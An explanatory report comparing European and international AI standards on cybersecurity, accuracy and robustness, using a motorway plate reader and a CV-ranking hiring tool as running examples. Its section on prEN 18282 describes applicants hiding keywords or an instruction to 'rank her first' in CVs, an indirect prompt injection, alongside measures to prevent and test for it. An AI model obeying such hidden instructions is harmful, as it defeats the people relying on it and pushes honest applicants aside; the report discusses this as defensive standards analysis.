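A security standard can reasonably leave bad weather and shaking cameras to other documents, but this becomes a problem when an organisation treats the standard as a complete list of what can go wrong with AI. For the motorway operator, that list would include the driver with the sticker but not the lorry that shakes the camera out of focus.

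The point about consequences for other people is at least as serious. When the plate reader bills the wrong driver, that driver loses money, but the operator may not. An operator that considers only threats to itself could rank this risk near the bottom.

The gap on insiders matters less for an organisation with an ISMS, because access restrictions, logging and background checks already apply to its own staff.

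#### What it adds to an ISMS

An organisation can put measures from ISO/IEC 27090 directly into its Statement of Applicability. The new standard also gives auditors a list of AI threats, so the auditor of the motorway operator that never considered altered plates can now ask why evasion is missing from the risk register. The operator still doesn't have to follow the guidance, but it will find it much harder to justify the omission by saying it never thought of the threat.

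### What prEN 18282 covers and what it leaves out

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is the draft of prEN 18282 that went to public enquiry in May 2026. A free sample includes the contents list, introduction, scope and most of the definitions. The requirements, in clauses 5 to 12, are only in the paid text, so the sample shows which subjects the draft covers and roughly how much space each gets, but not what a provider has to do about them.

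The draft covers only risks that are specific to AI. Ordinary cybersecurity requirements for servers, networks and software still apply, but CEN-CENELEC put them outside the scope. The project description in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* also states that the draft addresses cybersecurity for AI "and not conventional cybersecurity". The hiring company could meet all the draft's requirements for stopping hidden text and still protect its applicant database with a weak password.

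The ISMS appears in Annex B, alongside AI management systems and good software engineering. The annex is informative, so it contains recommendations but no requirements. The draft also has no normative references, which are other documents that a user must follow to comply. A provider could therefore meet this standard without an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or even an ISMS.

The certificate still has some use for the provider, which must deal with conventional attacks and can sensibly do so through an ISMS. The two documents complement each other quite well because each covers the other's weak areas, but neither can replace the other. A certificate holder that wants to follow prEN 18282 still has to do nearly all of the work that standard requires.

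The draft is mainly for high-risk systems, though CEN-CENELEC allow others to use it. The motorway operator could adopt it voluntarily, or its customers could write it into a contract.

### Model evasion, clause by clause

The draft defines model evasion as an attack in which the attacker can alter a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs or classes of inputs. The example is again the applicant who hides text in her CV, this time keywords copied from the job advert.

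#### Clause 5: the framework

Clause 5 sets up the overall framework and covers the outcomes it has to achieve, as well as the relationship between threats, vulnerabilities and measures. For hidden keywords, the vulnerability is that the model reads text no human can see. The threat is an applicant who exploits this, and a measure could be software that removes the hidden text.

#### Clause 6: the circumstances

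The provider next looks at the system's context, assets, and conditions of use. CEN-CENELEC distinguish short-term "circumstances" from the long-term, structural "environment". An upload page open to the whole internet is part of the environment. A job advert that attracts 5,000 applicants in a weekend is a circumstance. It matters for evasion because the recruiter will have less time to read each CV.

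Annex D lists AI-specific assets. Unlike the annex on the ISMS, it is normative, so it forms part of the requirements.

#### Clauses 7 and 8: vulnerabilities and threats

Clause 7 deals with finding vulnerabilities and clause 8 with finding threats. Each has a part on linking its results to those of the other clause and to the measures. This should make gaps easier to spot, such as when the hiring company lists hidden keywords as a threat but can't link them to any measure.

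The ISO/IEC 27001 risk assessment allows the same analysis, but it doesn't require the organisation to look for weaknesses in a model. The draft has one part on the scope of AI-specific vulnerabilities and another on the scope of AI-specific threats, so a provider would find it much harder to overlook evasion.

#### Clause 9: the risk

The provider then decides which risks are relevant and whether to accept them. It can include the results in the risk management it already carries out for the whole AI system, since the draft doesn't create a separate risk management system.

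The definitions leave some room for disagreement about whose losses count. The general definition of risk, taken from the AI Act, is about harm and doesn't specify who suffers it. The definition of cybersecurity risk has a note about threats that "cause harm to an organization". If 10 applicants with hidden keywords push 10 honest applicants out of the top 50, the employer may still find somebody good and lose very little, but the honest applicants lose their chance of an interview.

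The introduction mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, so the better reading is that the applicants' losses count. A provider that considers only its own losses could accept the risk and stop here.

#### Clause 10: the measures

Clause 10 has sections on five families of problems: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. For each of them the draft arranges the measures under five headings. These are possible measures against hidden keywords:

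| Heading | What the hiring company could do |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Turn each CV into an image, so that the model reads only visible text |
| Detect | Compare the text in the file with the text in the image and flag any difference |
| Respond | Take a flagged CV out of the automatic ranking and have a person read it |
| Resolve | Fix the weakness and rank the affected applicants again |
| Control | Have recruiters read a random sample of CVs from outside the top 50 |

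prEN 18282 defines "control" more narrowly than ISO/IEC 27001, where any measure that changes a risk is a control. In the draft, a control limits, contains or manages the consequences of threats or attacks over time. The random sample fits this definition because it gives honest applicants who were pushed down another chance, rather than stopping anybody from cheating. A company that maps its existing controls to the draft by searching for the word "control" will get some wrong matches.

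A small change to the applicant's trick may move it to a different part of clause 10. If she instead hides an instruction to rank her first, and the tool uses a language model that follows it, the draft's term for the attack is indirect prompt injection. This attack fits most naturally in the clause's separate section on threats to generative AI. Converting the CV to an image would stop both tricks, but a filter for suspicious instructions would miss a plain list of keywords.

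#### Clause 11: the tests

Clause 11 differs most from a general security catalogue. Control 8.29 of ISO/IEC 27002 calls for security testing but does not mention testing the model. This draft has separate parts on testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model, and on red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers. It also covers the events in a system's life that trigger testing.

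The part on adversarial testing covers the choice of relevant attacks, the design and execution of the test, and assumptions about what the attacker knows. These assumptions can greatly affect the result. For example, testers who know only the upload page might get 3 out of 100 manipulated CVs into the top 50, while testers with a copy of the model get 60 in. The company could truthfully report an attack success rate of 3% or 60%, so a buyer needs to know how much the testers knew.

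The clause ends with acceptance criteria.

#### Clause 12: the records

Finally, the provider documents the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, technical measures and tests, and covers cybersecurity in the instructions for use. The hiring company's file on hidden keywords should let an inspector trace the problem from the open upload page to the test result. A Statement of Applicability is much less useful for this because it doesn't show how well a model resisted an attack.

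### When a provider can do something else

CEN-CENELEC recognise that AI security techniques are still developing and are more mature for some types of system than others. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

This is sensible. If the hiring company rents its language model from a large AI developer and can't retrain it, a rule requiring retraining would exclude the company from the market, even if converting CVs into images worked better.

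But the provider is the first to judge what is reasonably attainable, and it has an interest in the answer. Hiring tools don't need an outside assessment, so nobody else has to read the provider's justification before the tool goes on sale. An authority might read it later, perhaps after a complaint.

A test result would make the justification far more convincing. "We couldn't retrain the model, so recruiters check the results" only describes what the company does. If the company adds that recruiters caught 188 of 200 manipulated CVs (94%) in a trial, readers can argue about whether that rate is high enough.

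CEN-CENELEC also state that the draft can't guarantee protection against all possible attacks, so a successful attack would not prove that the provider had ignored the standard.

### What happened after the enquiry

The public enquiry on the draft started on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date, as iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* shows. In Lithuania, people could comment from 15 May to 14 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from the national standards body, LSD.

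Normally a European standard then goes to a formal vote, and the Lithuanian page still shows this as the next step. But in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC introduced a faster route for AI standards, which they call exceptional and temporary. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that if the enquiry has a positive outcome and they skip the formal vote, they will address the comments in the next version of the standard.

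The same package included small drafting groups of experts already active in the work, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks earlier, the technical board had put on hold new AI proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request for standards.

These measures target the committee responsible for prEN 18282, so the draft can probably use the faster route. This would save months but somewhat reduce the standard's quality. For example, if a national body commented in June that the acceptance criteria were too vague, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with those criteria and improve them in the second edition. Providers would use the first edition in the meantime.

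As of early December 2026, CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result of the enquiry. An undated fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists prEN 18282 as still under development, although the quality management standard EN 18286 is already out. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency around the development of AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

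The iTeh Standards entry gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, but the entry dates from the start of the enquiry, so the date could easily slip. The EU would then have to cite the standard in its Official Journal. If the January date holds, the EU will have almost eleven months to do this before Article 15 starts to apply to hiring tools.

### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is the final text of EN 304 223 and is free to download in full. The public enquiry ran until 24 November 2025, according to LSD's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and ETSI adopted the standard two weeks later, on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

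The standard developed from an April 2025 technical specification. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported that the specification had 13 principles and 72 items that an organisation could track. The final standard has the same number of each. The principles cover a system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life.

ETSI assigns each duty to a role. If the motorway operator buys its plate reader from a supplier, the supplier is the "developer" and the motorway operator is the "system operator". Each provision also uses either "shall", for a requirement, or "should", for a recommendation. These are the most relevant provisions on testing:

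| Provision | Who has to act | Shall or should | What ETSI asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Developer | Shall | Test every released model, application and system as part of a security assessment |
| 5.2.5-2 | System operator, with the developer's support | Shall | Test the system before deployment |
| 5.2.3-3 | Both | Shall | Re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use |
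| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | Should | Use independent security testers with relevant skills |
| 5.2.5-4.1 | Developer | Should | Check that outputs don't give users unintended influence over the system |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developer | Should | Treat a major update as a new version and test its security again |
| 5.4.2-4 | Both | Should | Monitor performance for changes that could affect security |

The first row closes the loophole in control 8.29 of ISO/IEC 27002, because ETSI requires a test of the model itself.

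However, the standard doesn't specify how much testing is enough. One supplier might hire specialists to try 2,000 altered plates while another asks an engineer to try 20, and both would have tested the model as part of a security assessment. The standard recommends independent testers, which would help, but the second supplier can decline to use them and still meet every requirement.

The rule on re-running evaluations could be very useful to the motorway operator. If the supplier measured 98% accuracy on Dutch plates, the operator would have to repeat the evaluation itself and could add Polish plates at the same time. But ETSI doesn't specify which evaluations to repeat or on what data, and repeating the supplier's test on the same photos will probably give the same result.

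#### Evasion in the ETSI standard

Provision 5.1.2-2, the most ambitious, requires developers and system operators to make sure that their systems can withstand "adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Taken literally, this is impossible for most models, because somebody who searches long enough will usually find an input that makes the model fail. The requirement makes more sense when read with 5.1.3-1.3, which lets system operators choose controls according to cost and their own tolerance for risk, as an ISMS does.

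The provision on threat modelling gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples of attacks to consider, but not evasion. These are only examples, and an organisation can't sensibly meet 5.1.2-2 without considering evasion. Still, a team that copies the three examples into a template could miss evasion, which matters most for a plate reader.

The provision on unintended influence has a similar weakness. It mentions system operators and end-users, but in a hiring tool the end-user is the recruiter, and the person who hides keywords is an applicant. A strict reader could argue that this recommendation doesn't cover hidden keywords, though a developer should test for them anyway.

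#### Its link to ISO/IEC 27001 and the AI Act

ETSI EN 304 223 lists ISO/IEC 27001 among the references for its principle on managing threats and risks. The reference is informative, so an organisation can follow EN 304 223 without an ISMS. An organisation with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can also fail to meet EN 304 223, for example by never testing its model.

An organisation can use a companion document on assessing conformance, ETSI TS 104 216, to show that it follows the standard. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) covers adversarial attacks as well as ordinary software testing methods such as differential testing, which gives the same input to comparable systems and looks for different answers. If two plate readers give different results for the same photo, at least one of them is wrong.

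EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Estonian standards body EVS lists "None" under related directives or regulations in its catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Buyers can confuse the standard with a future EN 18282, since both would be European standards on AI cybersecurity. Of the two, only prEN 18282, which CEN and CENELEC are drafting, is meant to support Article 15(5).

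### Do the standards set a threshold?

None of the 72 provisions in EN 304 223 specifies a minimum success rate, a maximum error or the number of test inputs.

ISO/IEC 27090 can't set a binding threshold because it is guidance. Only the paid text would show whether it suggests any figures.

It is less certain whether prEN 18282 sets a pass mark. According to its scope, the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal, and clause 11.9 covers acceptance criteria. But the contents list shows that clauses 11.7, 11.8, 11.9, 12 and 12.1 all start on page 39, so the acceptance criteria take up only part of a page. That is hardly enough room for separate thresholds for hiring tools, medical devices and every other kind of high-risk system.

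A single threshold for all AI systems would make little sense. An employer may accept a hiring tool that is fooled by 2% of manipulated CVs, but a hospital should not accept a medical device that misses a tumour in 2% of manipulated images. The draft most likely lets the provider choose the figures and sets conditions for choosing them, though a buyer would need the paid text to confirm this. Such a criterion can still be objective if, for instance, the provider has to fix its threshold before the test and publish both the threshold and the result.

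### Do they cover errors without an attacker?

The blurred photo of a number plate is a good test, because the model gets it wrong and nobody has attacked anything.

ISO/IEC 27090 largely leaves such errors out, as its critics complain.

The definitions in prEN 18282 come close to covering failures that no attacker caused. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that results in "significantly different and unwanted behaviour". This definition doesn't mention an attacker, so it includes a photo blurred by a passing lorry. But CEN-CENELEC define cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against malicious third parties, which excludes accidental blurring.

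The section on model flaws may also lead a provider to find and fix the causes of some accidental errors. The longer sample in the iTeh Standards entry defines a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system. A note adds that flaws exist independently of external attacks. The tendency to confuse 8 with B, for example, is a weakness that existed before any driver thought of using a sticker. But the provider would still be looking for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so it might ignore an error that only happens in fog.

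CEN-CENELEC expect providers to use the draft together with other standards for the AI Act, including separate drafts on accuracy and robustness.

EN 304 223 covers accuracy and robustness more fully than the other standards. Provision 5.1.2-2 refers to "unexpected inputs", which don't have to come from an attacker, so a blurred photo can reasonably count as one. Provision 5.4.2-2 recommends analysing logs to check that models continue to produce the desired outputs, and it mentions data drift, a gradual change in the inputs, as a possible cause of problems. If the government introduced a new typeface for number plates, an operator that followed this advice would have a fair chance of noticing. But ETSI only recommends the analysis, and logs alone won't reveal a wrong reading that looks normal.

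Even the requirement on unexpected inputs lets the companies involved make the most important decision, which is how many errors are acceptable. The supplier and the motorway operator must ensure that the plate reader withstands blurred photos, but they can decide whether a reader that misreads 6% of them meets the requirement.

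## Standards for AI management, accuracy and robustness

The security standards leave most of accuracy and natural robustness to other documents. Two of these are already available: ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, and EN 18286, a European standard on quality management under the AI Act. The European standards on accuracy and robustness are at a much earlier stage.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

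ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments, controls and reviews that an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. It has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, with its own list of controls in Annex A, and outside bodies can certify organisations against it.

The controls address a model's behaviour much more directly. Control A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and to specify criteria for doing so. The guidance suggests recording the test methods, how well the test data represent the intended use, and what a system must achieve before release. It also mentions acceptable error rates, which the guidance in ISO/IEC 27002 does not.

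Control A.6.2.6 covers operation, including monitoring of the system's performance. According to the guidance, performance can change because the incoming data change, even if the model doesn't keep learning, as with the new typeface for number plates. A motorway operator that followed this advice would keep checking its plate readings even if nobody had filed a change request.

However, the organisation chooses the metric, the test data and the threshold. Suppose two suppliers of plate readers both hold the certificate:

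| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Own release criterion for rain | 97% | 85% |
| Test result in rain | 96% | 88% |
| Decision | Hold the model back | Release the model |

Both suppliers followed their procedures, but only B's model, the worse of the two, goes on sale. An auditor would have grounds to object to B's criterion only if it conflicted with another of B's commitments, such as a contract. Robustness is also optional, because an informative annex lists it as one of the objectives an organisation might adopt.

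The certificate is still better evidence about a model than an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, because the auditor has a reason to ask for the test records. A buyer can ask for the same records and check whether the test criteria fit its needs.

### EN 18286 and the presumption for Article 17

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, including procedures for testing before, during and after development. The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could cover this article and ruled the standard unsuitable. It explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk and that their management systems have different overall objectives.

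ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If the hiring tool overlooks one in ten suitable nurses, an employer with plenty of applicants may see little risk to its own objectives, but the nurses are still harmed. ISO/IEC 42001 narrows this difference by also requiring an assessment of how AI systems affect individuals and society, but the organisation decides how much of that effect it will accept.

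CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a European standard for this purpose, EN 18286:2026. It came out in the summer, according to *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, a German article from Dr. Datenschutz. On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the standard's reference, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es.

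EN 18286 is meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, as Adam Leon Smith explained in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* when the draft went to public enquiry. It gives no such presumption for Article 15, so a provider that follows the standard fully still has to show separately that its system is accurate, robust and secure.

The two articles are connected, though. The enquiry draft of CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001 also considers what customers expect. Under the draft's definition, a hiring tool that recruiters like but that breaks Article 15 would be of poor quality. The quality management system therefore has to help the provider meet Article 15, but this doesn't determine how accurate the tool must be.

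The draft also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements, and validation also confirms that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. Suppose the hiring company requires its tool to give the same CV the same score every time. If a test shows that it does, the company has verified this requirement. But a tool that gives every CV a score of 50 would also pass, so the requirement isn't adequate for finding suitable applicants.

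A company could run this kind of check under ISO/IEC 42001 as well. The main differences are in purpose and legal effect:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Providers of AI systems |
| Purpose | Responsible management of AI in line with the organisation's objectives | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Presumption of conformity | None | Article 17 |
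| Who chooses the accuracy threshold | The organisation | The provider, which also has to satisfy Article 15 |

A supplier that advertises "the EU's harmonised AI standard" may be truthfully referring to EN 18286, but a buyer could easily mistake this for a claim about the product's performance.

### The European standards on accuracy and robustness

The Commission asked for standards on accuracy and robustness as two separate items. StandICT.eu's call for experts, *contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, lists them as items 6 and 7 of the request, after logging, transparency and human oversight.

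CEN and CENELEC first covered accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2, the second part of the AI trustworthiness framework series. A comment period on this draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian catalogue entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*.

The plan then changed, and the catalogues are not fully up to date. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists part 2 as "Transparency". DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still has "Accuracy and robustness" in the title of part 2, but the abstract describes a standard on transparency. Separate projects for accuracy and robustness began on 4 August 2026, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists them as parts 4 and 5 respectively.

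The committee seems to have given each of the five items in the Commission's request its own part, which would leave part 3 for human oversight. The status in early December 2026 was as follows:

| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Sent to public enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency, formerly accuracy and robustness | DIN lists a draft for January 2027 |
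| 4 | Accuracy | Project open, no published draft listed |
| 5 | Robustness | Project open, no published draft listed |

The date for part 1 comes from another catalogue entry, iTeh's *prEN 18229-1*. Readers looking for the European robustness standard need part 5, because a search for the old title leads to a draft about transparency.

Covering accuracy and robustness in separate parts makes sense because they need different tests, but the two parts have to use compatible measures. A robustness test compares performance on disturbed inputs with performance on normal ones. If part 4 measured accuracy as the share of licence plates read correctly and part 5 measured robustness by the average confidence score, a provider couldn't tell how much accuracy its system lost in the rain.

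#### Will they be ready in time?

In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC aimed to have the key standards for the AI Act available by the fourth quarter of 2026. The standards on accuracy and robustness will miss that date.

EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps take. Its public enquiry began on 30 October 2025, and the Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, just under a year later. Article 15 starts to apply to hiring tools and other Annex III systems on 2 December 2027. To be cited by then at the same pace, the drafts on accuracy and robustness would have to enter public enquiry by about mid-December 2026.

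Drafts not yet listed in any catalogue look very unlikely to become cited standards in time. CEN and CENELEC could go faster, for instance by skipping the formal vote, but many providers will probably have to meet Article 15 before they can rely on a cited standard for it. Product manufacturers have until August 2028, so they are more likely to have one in time.

### What providers can use in the meantime

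Most providers of Annex III systems can assess their own systems without a harmonised standard, but they then lose the presumption of conformity. Their technical documentation therefore has to explain why they chose their metrics, disturbances and thresholds, and why the results are good enough.

The Commission said in its reply to the Ombudsman that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It wasn't planning to adopt common specifications in place of harmonised standards, but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. Test methods exist, including the ISO/IEC 24029 series for neural networks, but following them gives no legal presumption of conformity.

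#### The Spanish robustness guide

Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a practical guide to robustness for companies (AESIA, 2025). The agency developed it through Spain's regulatory sandbox, where companies and authorities try out the AI Act's requirements together. The guide isn't legally binding, and the agency presents it as help until harmonised standards are available.

It covers the choice of metrics, validation, monitoring, backup plans and systems that continue to learn, and includes a self-assessment questionnaire. It also advises that a system be able to stop in a controlled way when its robustness can't be adequately guaranteed. For the hiring tool, this could mean passing CVs in an unfamiliar file format to a recruiter instead of scoring them.

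One of the guide's examples is a system that detects false reports, such as an invented complaint of a crime. The worst error is to classify a true report as false, because nobody may then deal with it properly. AESIA wants to know whether small changes in wording alter the classification, and describes this procedure:

1. Select equal numbers of true and false reports from the verification data.
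2. Take a large general list of Spanish words.
3. Create new versions of each report by randomly changing 5% of its words.

As a hypothetical example, the company might take 200 true and 200 false reports and create ten versions of each, or 4,000 in total. Suppose the classification changes in 120 of them, or 3%. If 90 of those changes are from true to false, the rate is 4.5% for true reports (90 of 2,000) and 1.5% for false reports (30 of 2,000). The company should set a separate threshold for the more harmful error, because an overall rate that seems acceptable can hide a higher rate for that error.

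The procedure can change a report's meaning. Each new version of a 200-word report has ten changed words, and one of them might be the word for what the thief took. The correct classification could then change too, so the new version would no longer be a proper perturbation. Random words also produce sentences that no real person would write. A better test would use synonyms, spelling mistakes and regional expressions, and have people check a sample to confirm that the meaning is the same.

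AESIA also explains that such a test is local, meaning it covers only inputs close to those in the sample. An image classifier that still recognises one car after a five-degree rotation may not recognise another car. The agency recommends extending local tests as widely as possible.

The guide names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness. That was reasonable in December 2025, but parts 4 and 5 now cover them. Providers can still use the guide's testing advice because it doesn't depend on the standard's number.

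### Robustness of what, to what, and in which use case?

When a draft of part 5 appears, it may not be much more detailed than the Act. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that standards writers can't specify a good robustness test without knowing what the system is for.

They start with the intuitive idea that a model is robust if small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. This is too imprecise to test until somebody decides what counts as small, which changes matter, and which part of the output has to stay the same. Each decision makes the definition more useful for one system and less suitable for others.

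Tamponi and colleagues divide the problem of robustness into "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that has to remain stable, and "robustness to what", the disturbances the system has to withstand.

A video filter for children should let through only harmless videos, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A shop that uses AI to detect shoplifters may prefer to catch most of them and accept some false alarms. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference.

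The plate reader shows why it matters for robustness. Suppose a motorway operator and an unstaffed car park use the same model, which gives no reading when its confidence is low:

| Per 1,000 cars | Dry weather | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Readings given | 980 | 800 |
| Correct readings | 970 | 792 |
| Share of given readings that are correct | 99% | 99% |
| Cars without a reading | 20 | 200 |

The motorway operator mainly wants to avoid billing the wrong driver. The readings it receives are as reliable in rain as in dry weather, and employees can look at the other 200 photos later. At the car park, rain means that the barrier stays down for 200 drivers instead of 20. The model behaves identically for both customers, but it is robust to rain only for the motorway operator.

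For the second part, Tamponi and colleagues identify three things that determine which disturbances and tests are relevant:

- **The use case:** Protection against attackers is crucial for a self-driving car, but may not matter to a researcher who uses a model to forecast the spread of a virus.
- **The data:** Testers can add blur or bad weather to images, while text needs changes to characters, words or sentences.
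- **The model:** Different designs are sensitive to different disturbances. Some training techniques improve accuracy on normal inputs but can make certain models easier to attack.

How much loss of performance is acceptable also depends on what the system is used for. A drop from 98% to 95% might be fine for a photo album but not for a system that helps doctors choose a treatment.

#### Why general standards stay vague

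In standards work, a "horizontal" document applies across sectors and a "vertical" one applies to a single sector. The AI Act is horizontal, so it sets general aims and leaves the technical detail to standards. If the standards are horizontal too, they can easily be too general to supply that detail, which leaves the provider to work it out.

Tamponi and colleagues find ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, the only international robustness document that Europe had adopted when they wrote, highly generic. They expect a planned extension with tests and metrics to still cover only neural networks. They call this technical report a harmonised standard at one point, but the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman shows that the Official Journal hadn't cited any standard for the AI Act by then.

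Later evidence supports their worry. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for the new accuracy standard describes it as "not specific to any particular sector". When the Commission reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, one of the main problems it found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

#### The layered proposal

Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping horizontal standards as one of several layers. Horizontal standards would set common terms and principles, while standards for particular domains would identify the relevant risks at each stage of a system's life and help providers choose suitable practices for their application.

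A regularly updated repository would hold the practices, benchmarks and lessons from regulatory sandboxes. Providers could propose new methods and share their experience. The entry for license plate readers, for example, might include a set of foreign plates, a method for simulating rain, and a warning about a typeface that many models misread.

### Does a general law need general standards?

There is a reasonable case for keeping the standards general. Annex III alone covers eight areas, from hiring to border control, and each contains many kinds of systems. Writing a separate standard for each kind would take years, and the standards might contradict each other and would leave new products without any standard. A company that sells software to both hospitals and employers would have to follow several. CEN and CENELEC are already late with one general standard on robustness, so they seem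 unlikely to manage twenty specialised ones.

A general standard can also be strict without setting a threshold itself. It could require a provider to base its test disturbances on conditions recorded where the system will operate, set their severity and the threshold before the test, and publish the results for each disturbance. A hiring company and a robot maker could both follow these rules.

If a standard only requires testing under "relevant disturbances", two laboratories can both follow it and reach opposite results for the same plate reader. One applies a light blur, measures 97.5% and passes the model against a threshold of 97%. The other applies a heavy blur, measures 89% and fails it.

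This would be a problem under the Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards, which calls for clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for reproducible tests that can show compliance objectively. Strict procedural rules would reduce the differences between the two laboratories, but they wouldn't determine how much blur is realistic on a motorway or how many wrong bills are acceptable, because that requires knowledge of motorways and billing.

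Tamponi and colleagues are right about what the standards should eventually contain, but there is a stronger case for writing general standards first. The December 2027 deadline is so close that a good general procedure is more useful than a plan for sector standards that nobody has started. Sector documents could follow where many companies sell similar systems.

An independent reviewer would also have to check the repository's entries, because suppliers have an incentive to propose tests that their own products pass. The methods would be informative, so using one wouldn't give a provider a presumption of conformity.

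### Who can see the standards?

The Commission's reply arose from a 2025 complaint to the European Ombudsman about how the AI standards were being written. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, made the complaint. It wanted the public to know who the experts work for and to see the minutes and working documents. It also argued that a few large companies dominated the work.

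The Commission cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This counts against the charge of domination but isn't conclusive, because an independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients. The complaint asked for consultants to disclose their clients. The committee is large, with about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting, according to ETUC.

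The European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency on 27 November 2026, two days after closing the case without a finding of maladministration, according to the case record published with the Commission's reply (European Commission, 2026). The Ombudsman was therefore asking for better practice, not accusing the Commission of breaking the rules.

#### Finished standards and drafts

In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court didn't decide whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

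In the Commission's view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. The effect on someone who wants to check a supplier's claim is quite odd:

| Document | How an outsider can read it |
|---|---|
| EN 18286, cited | Ask the Commission for access, or buy it |
| prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, not cited | Read it during a public enquiry, or buy the draft |
| Accuracy and robustness drafts, not yet at enquiry | Join the work through a national standards body |
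| ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001, not cited for the AI Act | Buy them |

A large company can easily afford one standard, but checking coverage means comparing several, often including older editions. A job applicant who suspects a hiring tool treated her unfairly is unlikely to buy them all.

Free catalogue entries and contents lists show which subjects a standard covers, but not what it requires or recommends. A heading such as "Verification and validation" doesn't show whether the standard requires a test on disturbed inputs, recommends one or never mentions it. Readers without the full text often have to rely on somebody else's summary or mapping, where mistakes are hard to spot. For example, Open Security Architecture's free mapping mislabels the ISO/IEC 42001 control on deployment, and readers would need the standard itself to notice.

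Tamponi and colleagues mention that limited access has a similar effect on research, leading people to use other definitions of robustness. Two papers may then both report that a model is robust while using different definitions.

These rules may change. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed a regulation in October 2026 to replace the EU's current law on standardisation. In the meantime, a buyer who can't read a standard can ask the supplier to quote the exact requirement it claims to meet and provide the test result that shows it does.

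## Measuring accuracy and resilience to disturbed inputs

A supplier's accuracy figure depends on which inputs it tested, how many it used and how it counted errors. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (TS 4213, 2022) sets rules for testing classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes. The tester chooses the task and the metric, prepares the data, collects the model's outputs and calculates the results. TS 4213 sets no pass mark, so the tester also needs a threshold for acceptable results.

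ISO and IEC registered a draft replacement on 29 May 2026, titled *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*. Its wider scope should suit a hiring tool better, since ranking applicants is closer to recommendation than to classification.

### Preparing an accuracy test

The motorway operator first writes down what it needs the plate reader for. It wants to send correct bills, so it counts a reading as correct only if every character is right. A model that gets 99% of characters right, with its errors scattered at random, reads only about 93% of seven-character plates without a mistake (0.99⁷ ≈ 0.932).

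The operator then collects test photos that represent the intended use, from all its cameras, day and night, in every season. Under TS 4213, none of these photos may be in the training data.

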